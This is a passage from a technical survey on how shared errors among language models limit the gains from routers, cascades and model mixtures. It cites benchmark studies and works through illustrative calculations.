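Shared errors also weaken the checks inside cascades and mixtures of agents. When Goel and colleagues had nine models grade the answers of 39 others without an answer key, the graders gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after adjusting for accuracy. A Qwen grader marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). If a cascade's verifying model would have made the same mistake about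 warfarin as the cheap model, it will probably accept the answer.

Confidence scores may also fail to reveal mistakes that models share. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 and Claude models were highly confident in the wrong answers they shared on hard science questions, though there were very few such answers.

### Copies of one model and mixtures of families

A mixture of agents can draw its drafts from one model run several times or from several models. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) compares the two. Its agents chose between a true and a false answer to questions about common misconceptions, and in some experiments bet on the result. The models were small (7 to 9 billion parameters) and came from four open families, Llama, Qwen, Mistral and GLM.

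The error correlation averaged 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between models from different families. Among copies, it ranged from 0.59 for Llama to 0.83 for Mistral. By the formula for correlated scores, ten copies of one model are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and a mix of ten Llama and Qwen forecasters is equivalent to about 2.3. A market of ten Llama copies was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single copy (70.2%), and enlarging the market to forty copies didn't help.

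A single model can provide some of this variety. When Begin and colleagues gave copies of Llama different roles, such as skeptic or domain expert, the correlation fell from 0.60 to 0.44 with no measurable loss of accuracy. Varying how randomly the copies chose their words lowered the correlation to 0.45 but reduced accuracy by 4.4 points.

Numerical estimates show a similar gap between copies of one model and mixtures of different models. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), about fifteen small models made rough estimates of unknown quantities. Errors correlated at 0.91 between two estimates from the same model and at 0.59 between estimates from different models. Thirty estimates from the same model were equivalent to 1.08 independent estimates, and thirty from different models were equivalent to 1.65.

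Begin and colleagues blame preference optimization, a training stage that pushes a model towards answers that raters prefer. In Tulu 3, an open model family with published intermediate versions, this stage raised the correlation between copies of the small model from 0.56 to 0.80 and between copies of the large one from 0.47 to 0.75. But training that makes a model more consistent will make its copies more alike, whether or not it makes the model more like other companies' models. In a related test in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, the average correlation between graders built from three different base models fell slightly after a short round of reward-based training, from 0.174 to 0.153. Neither experiment shows that preference training makes different companies' models fail together.

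### Forecasts of real events

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probability of each of 568 events from Metaculus, a public forecasting site, whose outcomes were already known. Each error was the forecast minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which makes the three models equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. Some models may have seen outcomes in their training data, but the correlation was still 0.78 after removing the questions where this seemed most likely.

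This measure exaggerates how much the models' reasoning has in common. Suppose two forecasters give a 50% chance of heads to every toss of a fair coin. Their errors are always identical, so the correlation is 1, even though neither has made a mistake. Any unpredictable event inflates the correlation to some degree in the same way.

All three models overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points, which is better evidence of a common weakness. They also did much worse than Metaculus's human crowd, with Brier scores (the average squared error of a forecast, so lower is better) between 0.161 and 0.183, compared with the crowd's 0.084. Much of the models' error was therefore avoidable, but asking a second company's model often wouldn't have prevented it.

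Kim and colleagues' third dataset, in which 20 models rated résumés for jobs, has a similar problem. The models' errors correlated at about 0.65, but Kim and colleagues measured errors against human ratings, so any quirk in a human rating counts as an error for every model. They also simulated firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms using different models, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if every firm had chosen at random. Some of those applicants may have had weak résumés, so shared mistakes may explain only part of the difference.

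### Hard questions or shared flaws?

Two students can miss the same exam question because they copied from each other or because the question was hard. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argue that studies of language models often fail to separate these explanations. (Nikhil Garg also worked on *Correlated Errors*, one of the two studies they re-examine.)

In an invented example, two models answer 100 easy and 100 hard questions. Each model is wrong on 10% of the easy questions and 50% of the hard ones, and their errors are independent within each group.

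| | Easy questions | Hard questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors by each model | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Questions both get wrong | 1 | 25 | 26 |
| Expected, allowing for difficulty | 1 | 25 | 26 |
| Expected from overall accuracy alone | – | – | 18 |

Each model is wrong on 30% of all questions, so under a baseline that ignores difficulty, both should fail on 9%, or 18 questions. They fail together on 26, which is no more than expected once the baseline accounts for difficulty, but looks like monoculture under the first baseline. If they had failed together on 22 questions, the count would have been higher than expected under the first baseline and lower than expected under the second, so the choice of baseline would have reversed the conclusion.

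Jo and colleagues made this adjustment with item response theory, a method from exam design. It models the chance that model j is right on question i as

Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ),

where θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is how easy the question is, aᵢ is how strongly ability matters for it, and Φ turns the result into a probability. Only agreement beyond what this predicts counts as excess. On HELM, most of the excess disappeared and some pairs even agreed slightly less than expected. On Hugging Face it shrank, but models still formed clusters that followed their developers and families.

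Goel and colleagues had dismissed question difficulty as a major cause of agreement between models, because similarity rose only slightly on harder questions. The reanalysis makes that conclusion hard to defend for the overall level of agreement.

However, the adjustment can hide real monoculture, because it infers difficulty from the same models' answers. Suppose the 100 hard questions are hard only because both models' training data lacked information about a new drug. A third model with this information would get most of them right. The questions would then no longer look hard for models in general, and the first two models' joint failures would again look like a shared flaw.

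On HELM, for example, Jo and colleagues found almost no excess agreement when they analyzed only OpenAI's models, but more appeared as they added other companies' models. They consider the HELM evidence inconclusive, since the models may all be too similar for the analysis to reveal what they have in common.

A flexible enough baseline can account for any pattern of shared failure. For example, if the baseline labels each question with the exact list of models that fail on it, no shared failure is left to explain. Researchers therefore have to decide in advance which kinds of agreement they consider normal.

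A single unusual model can also strongly affect the result of such a measurement. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) found that, apart from differences in overall skill, the largest pattern in 24 models' errors was a preference for certain answer letters. This pattern depended on one very small Llama model.

The choice of baseline doesn't change what a router can achieve. In the example, both models fail on the same 26 of 200 questions whichever baseline is used, so an oracle router gets 174 right. A developer who wants to raise that ceiling needs to know why both models fail, because adding a model trained on different information helps only if they share a gap in what they learned.

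### What a pool from several developers offers in late 2026

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* provides the best evidence on recent commercial models. It had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two answers was better on 400 examples, and each was right 91–93% of the time. Their error correlation was 0.56, so together they provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Using models from different companies made little difference. Across six leading models, the error correlation averaged 0.42 for pairs from different companies and 0.40 for pairs of Google's Gemini models.

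If two models each have an error rate of 8% and their errors have a correlation of 0.56, then when one is wrong, the other is right only about 40% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss between two options.

Adjusting for question difficulty barely changed the correlation between the leading models' errors. But the difficulty measure was based on the errors of small open models, which barely correlated with the leading models' errors (0.07). It could easily miss questions that are hard only for strong models.

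Wrong answer keys could also produce much of the correlation. Suppose judges are really right 95% of the time, with independent errors, but 4% of the keys are wrong. Each judge then appears to be right 91% of the time, and their apparent errors correlate at about 0.40.

Adding weak models to a pool lowers the average correlation between errors but doesn't necessarily make the pool more accurate, since even random answers would be uncorrelated with the other models' errors. When five small open models joined the six leading ones, the panel went from being equivalent to 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. Yet the larger panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

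Some strong models may differ much more. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.12 between Claude's and Gemini's deviations on 62 tasks, while most of the other models correlated at about 0.90. The study is small and its measure is unusual, so it is weak evidence about pools in general.

A reasonable working estimate of the correlation between the errors of capable models from different developers is 0.4 to 0.6, excluding the forecasts, whose figure is inflated. If two such models are each right 90% of the time, a perfect router between them would be right on about 94–95% of queries, compared with 99% if their errors were independent. Averaging scores from any number of such models would be equivalent to averaging at most 1.7 to 2.5 independent scores.

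This estimate is uncertain for late-2026 products. Most of the figures come from older or smaller models, and the tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 cover only judging tasks. More accurate models tend to make more similar errors, but this finding comes from comparing weaker and stronger models, so it doesn't show how a pool changes as developers update it. All these experiments use short answers, such as a letter, a number or a verdict. Long coding or research tasks give models more ways to go wrong, so the models' failures could be more varied, or they could still start from the same misunderstanding.

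## Benchmark experiments on where trained routers send queries

A perfect router could still gain four or five points by choosing between two capable models whose errors correlate at 0.4 to 0.6. Experiments measure how much of that gain trained routers achieve, and whether they use several models to do so.

### How developers train and test a router

A router's training data is a table with one row per query and one column per model. Each cell records whether the model answered correctly and what the answer cost. A small language model called an encoder turns each query into a list of numbers, so that similar queries get similar lists. The router learns to use those numbers to predict how likely each model is to answer correctly.

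The simplest method, a k-nearest-neighbors (kNN) router, involves hardly any learning. It finds the training queries most similar to the new one, for example the closest 50, and averages each model's results on them.

To weigh quality against price, many routers give each model the score

(1 − λ) × predicted chance of being right − λ × price

and choose the model with the highest. The price is scaled so that the most expensive model costs 1, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much price matters. Suppose a strong model has a 90% chance of being right and a price of 1, while a cheap one has an 80% chance and a price of 0.1. With λ = 0, the strong model wins by 0.90 to 0.80. With λ = 0.2, the cheap one wins by 0.62 to 0.52.

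Other routers use a budget instead. They rule out every model that would cost more than a set amount on the query, then pick the best of the rest regardless of price.

Hu, Bieker and colleagues (2024) built *RouterBench*, an early benchmark for routers. It stores 11 models' answers to about 36,500 queries, with a score and a cost for each answer. To test a router, a researcher has it choose a model for each query and looks up the score and cost of that model's answer. The researcher doesn't have to run the models again, can compare routers on the same answers, and can calculate the score of an oracle that always picks the best model.

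Stored answers also make it easy to calculate a random baseline. If a cheap model is right on 70% of queries at $1 per thousand, and an expensive one on 80% at $10, then sending a random half of the queries to each gives 75% at $5.50. A router has learned something useful about the queries only if it gets more than 75% right at the same price. Hu and colleagues found that their learned routers didn't clearly beat random mixing. A router's use of several models therefore doesn't show that it matches queries to models better than chance.

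### Paying for the strongest model when a cheaper one would do

GPT-4 is the strongest and most expensive model in RouterBench. In *When LLM Routers Overpay*, Lai, Chen and Ye (2026) gradually raised the budget for several routers and recorded how often each one called GPT-4. Its share rose quickly, and some routers ended up sending it nearly every query. An oracle that always picked the cheapest of the best-scoring models sent it fewer than 20% of queries.

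Lai and colleagues call this "strong-model over-selection under loose budgets". By their definition, a router overpays when it picks a model with the best score available within the budget, even though a cheaper model scores equally well. Overpaying is possible on about 95% of RouterBench queries, because several models at different prices usually get the same score. On MixInstruct, a benchmark with finely graded scores, exact ties are rare, and overpaying is possible on only 14% of queries even if near-ties count.

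A router can overpay without concentrating its traffic. If six models with different prices all answer a query correctly and a router picks one at random, it overpays five times out of six, even though it spreads its queries evenly. GPT-4's share of the calls is therefore better evidence of concentration than overpayment is.

To find out why routers favor GPT-4, Lai and colleagues split each model's score into two parts:

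score = the model's average score over all queries + a part specific to this query.

Suppose GPT-4's average score is 0.80 and a cheap model's is 0.70, and both would answer a simple arithmetic question correctly. Because the question looks easy, the router adds 0.05 to GPT-4's score and 0.08 to the cheap model's. The router still chooses GPT-4, by 0.85 to 0.78, because GPT-4 is better at other questions.

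The researchers then looked at cases where an expensive and a cheaper model did equally well, and measured how often each type of router preferred the expensive one. They repeated the measurement with only one part of the score:

| Type of router | Full score | Model average only | Query-specific part only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression (predicts each model's score) | 97.6% | 98.6% | 46.0% |
| Nearest neighbors | 78.8% | 94.8% | 47.7% |
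| Ranking (compares models in pairs) | 81.6% | 92.6% | 49.4% |
| Classification (names one winner) | 53.0% | 56.6% | 48.4% |

The query-specific parts barely favor either model, so the preference comes almost entirely from the averages. In classification routers, however, the averages depend on how often each model was labeled "winner" in the training data, and therefore on how the developer broke ties, so they needn't favor expensive models.

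Two other explanations fit the evidence less well. Differences between new queries and training queries can't be the whole cause, because the routers still overused GPT-4 on the queries they had trained on. Expensive models' scores also vary more, which could make them come out on top more often, but this can't explain most of the preference, because it remained largely in place when the variation was equalized. For kNN routers, averaging over more neighbors strengthened the preference, which makes sense because the average over a very large neighborhood is close to the model's overall average.

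Lai and colleagues also ran a controlled test with artificial scores. When they added only random noise, the expensive model won half of the close comparisons. When they also gave each model a small bonus based on its accuracy in training, the expensive model won 68–79% of them. Shuffling the bonuses among the models brought the rate back to about half. The test's design almost guarantees this result, so the table of real routers is stronger evidence.

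The first version of the paper, *When Routing Collapses* (February 2026), called the behavior "routing collapse". The revised version changed both the name and the explanation. It argues that near-ties between models can make a router's choices unstable, but don't explain why those choices are biased towards the expensive model.

The new name fits better because a router that behaves this way may be doing what its developer asked. In these tests, the router had to choose the model with the highest predicted quality within the budget, a rule that doesn't favor cheaper models when the budget is loose. A commercial decision model called Jev 1.14 had explicit instructions to ignore cost, and it overpaid on 79% of RouterBench queries. A model's average is also useful information. When the researchers removed it, the routers chose expensive models less often but often made more mistakes.

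### A remedy that breaks ties by price

Lai and colleagues propose a router called EquiRouter, which learns from pairs of models. If one model in a pair answered a training query better, its score should be higher. If both did equally well, the cheaper one's score should be higher. For each pair, the training penalty is

log(1 + exp(−(s₁ − s₂))),

where s₁ is the score of the model that should rank higher and s₂ the score of the other. The penalty is 2.13 if the preferred model trails by two points, 0.69 if they are tied, and 0.13 if the preferred model leads by two. EquiRouter can thus keep choosing GPT-4 where it is better, while learning to choose a cheaper model where it isn't.

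On RouterBench, EquiRouter matched GPT-4's accuracy at 89.1% of GPT-4's cost. The best of seven existing routers needed 97.5% of GPT-4's cost, and five of the seven didn't match its accuracy at any budget. EquiRouter also called GPT-4 less often than several competing routers, but at some budgets it still used GPT-4 more often than the oracle did.

The tie-breaking rule contributed little to this result. Without it, the router needed 89.3% of GPT-4's cost instead of 89.1%, and on the other three benchmarks the rule saved 1.0 to 1.5 percentage points. Most of the improvement must have come from other parts of the design, such as how the router combines information about the query and the model. The lead over other routers also depends on how the researchers divide the data. With 60% of the queries used for training instead of 40%, a router called MIRT matched GPT-4 at 88.7% of its cost, while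 EquiRouter needed 91.9%.

Even a saving of 11% can leave traffic very concentrated. If every query cost the same on GPT-4 and the other models were free, a router that spent 89% of the cost of using GPT-4 alone would send it 89% of queries, and the effective number of models would be at most 1.26.

A general penalty on price is a worse remedy than EquiRouter. A router trained to predict quality minus cost never got above 78.5% on RouterBench, compared with about 80.5% for EquiRouter and most of the existing routers. Its developers would save money but lose correct answers, a loss EquiRouter mostly avoids.

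### Different routers, nearly the same accuracy

Trained routers may send GPT-4 so much of the traffic because they can rarely tell when another model would do better. *The Routing Plateau* tests this with 21 routing methods on five benchmarks. On each benchmark, every method had the same pool of models, the same training queries and a choice of up to six encoders. Price didn't count.

| Benchmark | Models in pool | Accuracy of best method | Points below the oracle | Queries on which two routers choose different models |
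|---|---|---|---|---|
| RouterBench | 11 | 80.4% | 11.3 | 1–19% |
| Nine-by-30k | 9 | 68.4% | 14.3 | 3–53% |
| EmbedLLM | 112 | 67.5% | 30.5 | 16–53% |
| R2-Bench | 10 | 82.1% | 12.7 | 15–44% |
| SPROUT | 13 | 86.9% | 11.1 | 16–70% |

(The accuracies average over encoders. The best individual combinations of method and encoder were 10.6 to 29.4 points below the oracle. The last column covers pairs among 12 of the routers.)

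The five best methods on each benchmark were only 0.22 points apart on average, and the differences were not statistically significant. The simple kNN router was among the top methods on every benchmark.

On RouterBench, the routers hardly improved on a single model. TagRouter scored exactly 80.27% with each of three encoders, and IRT-Router got the same score with each of four, which suggests that in these cases they sent every query to the same model. If so, that model alone scores 80.27%, and the best method, at 80.39%, adds about a tenth of a point, while an oracle would have added more than eleven points.

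EquiRouter was also in the leading group, averaging 76.8% compared with 77.0% for the best method. When the researchers factored in price on Nine-by-30k, a benchmark they had built, EquiRouter came third on average, narrowly behind Zooter and KMeans. Its advantage in Lai and colleagues' tests therefore didn't reappear, although *The Routing Plateau* cites the February version of their paper and measures cost differently.

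Most of the gap to the oracle comes from a small share of the queries. The researchers call a query hard if the number of models that get it right is at most three or 30% of the pool, whichever is larger. On RouterBench, 13% of queries are hard. Routers were 52 points below the oracle on these and 5 points below it on the rest, so the hard queries accounted for 64% of the total gap. On the other benchmarks, they accounted for between 53% and 81%.

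The routers chose much the same mix of models for hard queries as for all queries, mainly those strongest overall. But the correct answers to hard queries came from many models. Spreading these queries more widely would help only if the routers could tell which model to use for which query, since a router with little information does best by choosing the strongest model each time.

Some of these correct answers may be lucky guesses, which count towards the oracle's score but which no router can predict. To check, the researchers ran each model ten times on the Nine-by-30k test queries and counted it as correct on a query only if most of its answers were right. The oracle's accuracy fell only from 82.7% to 81.7%. This rules out most of the luck that varies between runs, but a model that doesn't know the answer may pick the same option every time and sometimes be right.

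The researchers expanded the training set for Nine-by-30k from about 23,000 queries to 302,000, which required 2.8 million graded answers in total. This raised the average accuracy of eight routers by only 0.47 points. Adding a larger encoder and training it together with the router brought the total gain to 1.24 points, which left the routers 13.3 points below the oracle. A kNN router with the larger dataset and encoder, but no further training, matched the routers' average of 69.4%.

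The researchers conclude that a query alone may not contain enough information to predict which model will answer it correctly. They suggest letting the router see part of a model's attempt before deciding. If they are right, routers that decide from the query alone will keep favoring the strongest models, however much their training improves.

### When two routers disagree

Routers with the same accuracy can still choose differently. On SPROUT, some pairs of routers chose different models for 70% of queries. A patient who asks two pharmacies with different routers might therefore seem to get a real second opinion.

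But different models often led to the same result. When two routers on SPROUT chose different models, one was right and the other wrong in typically only 9.6% of cases. At that rate, even two routers that chose different models on 70% of queries would differ in correctness on only about 7%. If each router is wrong on 13% of queries, the second would be right on about a quarter of the queries the first gets wrong. If their errors were independent, it would be right on 87% of them.

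On RouterBench, the routers chose different models on at most 19% of queries, and typically one was right and the other wrong in 11% of those cases. A second router would therefore change whether the answer was correct on at most about 2% of queries.

These figures cover the routers' combined behavior, so they can't be used to separate overlap due to the models' shared mistakes from overlap on questions that nearly every model gets right. Either way, a patient who chooses a pharmacy with a different router gets less protection than the difference in traffic suggests.

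### Routers that send everything to the smallest model

A different training method can push a router toward small models instead of GPT-4. *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* describes routers for four of Google's Gemma 4 models, which have between 2 and 31 billion parameters. The routers were trained on 12,000 everyday instructions, each labeled with the cheapest model whose answer got full marks from a grading model. In 79.3% of cases, this was the smallest model. The grading model was a copy of one of the four, so it also graded its own answers.

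The researchers trained three routers to predict the label. One used a simple formula based on features such as query length, one was a small neural network with the same features, and one was a language model that read the text. All three chose the smallest model almost every time and so predicted about 79% of the labels correctly.

This concentration did reduce accuracy. On medical exam questions, a router got 39% right, about the same as the smallest model alone (38%), while the largest model scored 89%. One question asked which supplement a five-day-old breastfed boy needed. The router sent it to the smallest model, which answered "Rickets", the disease that the supplement prevents. The two largest models got it right.

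The researchers then gave the rarer labels more weight in training. The new router used all four models, and they take this as proof that the task can be learned, but the evidence for that is thin. It correctly identified 47% of the queries labeled for the smallest model, 13% and 9% of those for the middle two, and 55% of those for the largest. These figures average 31%, only slightly above the 25% expected from picking one of the four models at random.

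The paper also cites grading errors as a cause. On general-knowledge questions, the grading model gave full marks to only 58% of the largest model's answers, although 82% contained the correct letter. Such errors could mislead a router trained on those questions, but they can't explain this result because these routers were trained only on the everyday instructions.

Lai and colleagues found a similar problem on RouterBench. They trained a classification router to pick the cheapest of the best-scoring models, with extra weight on queries where that model was cheap. Its accuracy peaked at 57%, more than 20 points below EquiRouter's. Training taught both routers to favor cheaper models when answers are equally good. But EquiRouter is trained on comparisons between pairs of models, including how much their quality differs, while the classification router is trained only on which model won each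 query.

The two kinds of concentration look alike in traffic data but affect users very differently. A router that always calls GPT-4 wastes money on easy queries, and one that always calls the smallest model gets the difficult ones wrong.

### One model per subject, and larger pools

A router that can't predict individual answers may still be useful if it recognizes the subject of a query, because models often differ more between subjects than within them. The tests in *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* also included two of Meta's Llama models. One of these, Llama 3.1 70B, had the best average of any single model across six sets of questions, at 78.8%. The results imply that sending each set to whichever model did best on it would raise the average to 84.7%, because Gemma had a large lead in programming and a small lead in medicine.

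But that average gives each set the same weight, and the two programming sets together contain fewer than 1% of the queries. If every query has the same weight, the gain is only about 0.6 points. A router's potential gain from using different models therefore depends heavily on what people ask, and a benchmark's mix of questions may be very different from a pharmacy's. The general-knowledge results are also doubtful, because the same grading model gave Gemma far too few marks, so some of Llama's 23-point lead over Gemma may not be real.

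Routing by subject keeps several models in use without giving anyone a second opinion, since every medical question still goes to the same model.

*The Routing Plateau* reports that the best router on Nine-by-30k still fell short of the oracle within single subjects, by 6.5 points on mathematics and 15.6 points on reading and general questions. Many of the useful differences between models therefore lie within a subject, where routers struggle to find them.

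*LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares routers on a larger collection of stored answers and reaches similar conclusions. Many recent routers didn't reliably beat a simple baseline. Adding more models to the pool also brought diminishing returns, and choosing the models carefully mattered more.

On EmbedLLM, which has 112 models, the best routing method gets 67.5% of queries right, compared with about 98% for an oracle that always picks a correct model if there is one. A larger pool can widen this gap. Each added model raises the oracle's score if it correctly answers even one query that all the others get wrong, but it helps a router only if the router sends it the right queries, which is harder with 112 candidates. With more models, the oracle's score is also more likely to include lucky guesses.

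A single model from another developer can do more. *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* tested a DeepSeek model on a sample of 1,155 questions that all four Gemma models had failed. It solved 47% of those on general knowledge and 36% of those on medicine. The true benefit is probably smaller, since Gemma failed some of these questions only because its answers were cut off or badly graded.

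### Measuring variety with stored answers

None of these benchmarks measures behavioral diversity directly, but their stored answers contain much of the information needed. Researchers can calculate a router's effective number of models from its choices. They can also replay the same queries through two routers and count how often both fail. *The Routing Plateau* comes closest to this by comparing routers that disagree. More often, papers plot how frequently a router calls each model and give numbers only for accuracy and cost.

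RouterBench also stores the text of each answer, so researchers could check whether two correct answers to the same question differ in content. The routing studies use only the scores, which leaves price as the only difference between answers that score equally. If GPT-4 and a cheaper model both write good advice about a carbon tax and get equal scores, Lai and colleagues' oracle would always choose the cheaper model, even if every user then got the same argument. In MixInstruct, a good answer that takes a different approach may even get a lower score, because scores depend on resemblance to a reference text.

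Some measures can penalize a router for using a variety of models, even when every answer is correct. RouterArena, by Lu and colleagues, measures the share of queries for which a router picks the cheapest model that answers correctly. If three models are right on every query and a router divides its traffic evenly between them, it gives no wrong answers but picks the cheapest correct model only a third of the time. A router that sent everything to the cheapest of the three would get a perfect score on this measure.

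The choice of model pool also makes it hard to compare results across benchmarks. The kNN router came eleventh out of twelve on RouterArena's first leaderboard, which combines accuracy and cost, but kNN was one of the best methods on every benchmark in *The Routing Plateau*. RouterArena compares complete systems, some with pools of their own, while *The Routing Plateau* gives every method the same pool and training data. A router can therefore rank low on RouterArena because of its models or their prices, even if its method of choosing between them is sound.

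*Who Routes the Router* reviews routing benchmarks and criticizes their narrow sets of tasks, unbalanced model pools and oversimplified measures. The unbalanced pools matter most for where queries go, because if one model is far ahead of the others, as GPT-4 is in RouterBench, a good router will use it for nearly everything. That result is weak evidence of how the same method would behave with closely matched models. The paper proposes a pool of models with different strengths, which would give a router more reason to use several of them.

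The RouterBench results also come from a pool of models that is now more than two years old. Nine-by-30k is a better guide to recent systems because its nine models include DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast. Routers varied their choice of model more on Nine-by-30k than on RouterBench, and they were further below the oracle. They still favored the models that were strongest overall, so the concentration on RouterBench is unlikely to be only a result of GPT-4's old lead.

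All of these tests treat each query as a separate question with a fixed set of outcomes, but real users ask follow-up questions and their mix of topics changes. Benchmarks can therefore give a poor estimate of how concentrated a router's traffic will be in use. LiteLLM's router, for example, had much more concentrated traffic when handling RouterArena's prompts than when handling developers' conversations. Benchmarks provide more dependable evidence that current routers, given only the text of a query, can rarely predict when a usually weaker model will be right and the strongest one wrong, and that they leave most of the variety in their pools unused.

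## Analysis and experiments on cascades

A router chooses a model using only the query, but a cascade also uses the cheap model's answer to decide whether to call another model. How much this helps depends on how well the cascade's check catches wrong answers and how often the next model gets those queries right.

### The algorithm and its history

Cascades are an old technique in image recognition. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *FrugalGPT*, applied them to commercial language models. Their system works through a list of models that is the same for every query:

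1. The next model on the list answers the query.
2. A small scoring model reads the query and the answer, and estimates the answer's reliability as a number between 0 and 1.
3. If the score is above that model's threshold, the user gets the answer. Otherwise the system goes back to step 1. The last model's answer always stands.

Chen and colleagues trained the scoring model on questions with known answers. They then searched for the three models and the thresholds that gave the most correct answers within a budget. One task was to tell from a news headline whether the price of gold was rising or falling. The resulting cascade used GPT-J (threshold 0.96), then J1-L (threshold 0.37), then GPT-4. It cost 80% less than GPT-4 alone and was 1.5% more accurate.

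A cascade can beat its strongest member only if a weaker one is sometimes right where the strongest is wrong. GPT-J was right and GPT-4 wrong on about 6% of the headlines, and GPT-3 was right and GPT-4 wrong on 13% of the questions in a reading test. The search also favored varied lists of models by skipping lists whose models rarely disagreed. Today's models may differ less in this way, since Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models share more errors.

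*AutoMix* (2023) replaces the separate scoring model with self-verification, in which the model checks its own answer. Models are poor at correcting themselves, so the system treats this check as unreliable evidence. One version uses the check to estimate how likely the answer is to be right, and calls a larger model only if the expected improvement is worth the price.

A cascade always runs the cheap model first, so it saves money only if its check accepts enough of that model's answers. For two models, Elbakoury and colleagues show that the accepted share must exceed the cheap model's price divided by the expensive model's. If the expensive model costs 25 times as much, the check must accept more than 4% of the cheap model's answers.

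This rule can mislead when there are more than two models. In one of their examples, three models cost 1, 2 and 100, and the check on the cheapest accepts only 10% of queries, below the 50% that the rule requires. But removing the cheapest model raises the average cost from 12.8 to 22, because the check on the middle model rejects the queries that the cheapest used to answer, and they go to the model that costs 100.

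### Two models and a check

Suppose a cheap model is wrong on 20% of queries and an expensive one on 10%, and a perfect check catches every wrong answer. The cascade then fails only when both models fail. If their errors are independent, this happens on 20% × 10% = 2% of queries. If the cheap model shares all of the expensive model's errors, it happens on 10%, and the cascade is no more accurate than the expensive model alone. In general, if the models' errors have correlation r, both fail on

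2% + r × 12%

of queries, where 12% is √(0.2 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.9). At the correlations of 0.4 to 0.6 that seem typical of capable models, this gives about 7–9%. Even a perfect check would then remove only one to three points of the expensive model's 10%.

Real checks make mistakes. Suppose the check accepts a quarter of the cheap model's wrong answers and rejects a tenth of its right ones, so that 23% of queries go on to the expensive model:

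| Error correlation | Cascade's error rate, perfect check | Cascade's error rate, imperfect check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 7.3% |
| 0.5 | 8% | 11.2% |
| 0.67 (all the expensive model's errors are shared) | 10% | 12.5% |

(The last column assumes that the check catches shared and unshared errors equally well.)

At a correlation of 0.5, the cascade with the imperfect check makes more errors than the expensive model would alone. On queries that the cascade passes on, the user gets the expensive model's answer anyway, so only the accepted answers can make a difference:

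cascade's error rate − expensive model's error rate = share of queries accepted where only the cheap model is wrong − share accepted where only the expensive model is wrong.

If the cheap model shares all of the expensive model's errors, the last term is zero, and no check can make the cascade more accurate than the expensive model.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) describes this problem in cascades that grade work against a rubric, a list of criteria. A cheap judge called Jev Choice grades everything first, and the cascade accepts its more confident verdicts and passes the rest to a fallback judge. Jev Choice's confidence was somewhat informative, since on six of seven test sets with ordered grades, a correct verdict had higher confidence than a wrong one 57–70% of the time, where 50% would be chance. But even in the best cascade for each set, Jev Choice was right and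 the fallback wrong on at most 14 accepted verdicts.

Repeated errors, where both judges make the same mistake, were most common among the cheap judge's most confident verdicts. A cascade accepts these verdicts, and passing them to the expensive judge would rarely have helped. If a check misses only shared errors, the cascade in the bottom row of the table errs on 10% of queries instead of 12.5%, the same rate as the expensive model alone.

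Shared errors also make it risky to predict a cascade's accuracy from each model's average accuracy, as Elbakoury and colleagues warn. In the bottom row with a perfect check, the expensive model is right on 90% of all queries but on only half of those it receives.

Even an objective check may test the wrong thing. If a small model extracts the account number and total from an invoice, software can confirm that both fields contain numbers, but an incorrect number will also pass.

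### When the cheap model's confidence misleads

Many cascades call the next model whenever the current one's confidence is low. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, proved that the best rule for two models calls the expensive one when

P(expensive model is right on this query) − P(cheap model is right on this query) > c,

where c is the cost of the extra call in units of accuracy.

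Suppose a pharmacy's cheap model has a 40% chance of reading a smudged prescription correctly and a 70% chance of answering a dosing question correctly. The expensive model has the same 40% chance with the prescription but a 98% chance with the dosing question. If the pharmacy can afford only one call to the expensive model, a confidence rule uses it on the prescription and gains nothing. The best rule uses it on the dosing question and raises the chance of a correct answer by 28 percentage points.

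Confidence is enough when the expensive model is equally likely to be right on every query, because the queries with the lowest confidence are then also those with the most to gain. Jitkrittum and colleagues identify three situations where it can fail:

- The expensive model is a specialist that does well only on some queries.
- Some training labels are wrong, so neither model can do well on the affected queries.
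- The queries differ from those in the training data.

They tested the specialist case with image classifiers. A general model could pass pictures to a larger one trained on every dog picture in the dataset but only 2% or 4% of the others. The confidence rule sent difficult pictures of other things to the dog specialist. Comparing the two models' confidence gave clearly better results, but it required running both models on every picture, which a cascade is meant to avoid.

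Jitkrittum and colleagues therefore trained a small network to predict, from the general model's output alone, how much the specialist would help. The network also beat the confidence rule. But when the specialist had seen 8% of the other pictures, its advantage was harder to predict, and one version of the network did well on its training data but poorly on new pictures.

Confidence rules therefore suit pools in which one model is better on all kinds of input. They do worse when models have different strengths, which is when a pool can provide the most variety. All of these experiments used image classifiers, so the size of the effect in language models is uncertain.

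Language models also differ in how informative their confidence is. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) reports on cascades for educational assessment. Gemini Lite's confidence barely varied, so its cascade saved money but never matched the larger model's accuracy. Claude Haiku's confidence was much more informative. Its cascade matched the larger model's accuracy at close to the small model's cost, though the two models differed little in accuracy to begin with.

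### The best rule for longer cascades

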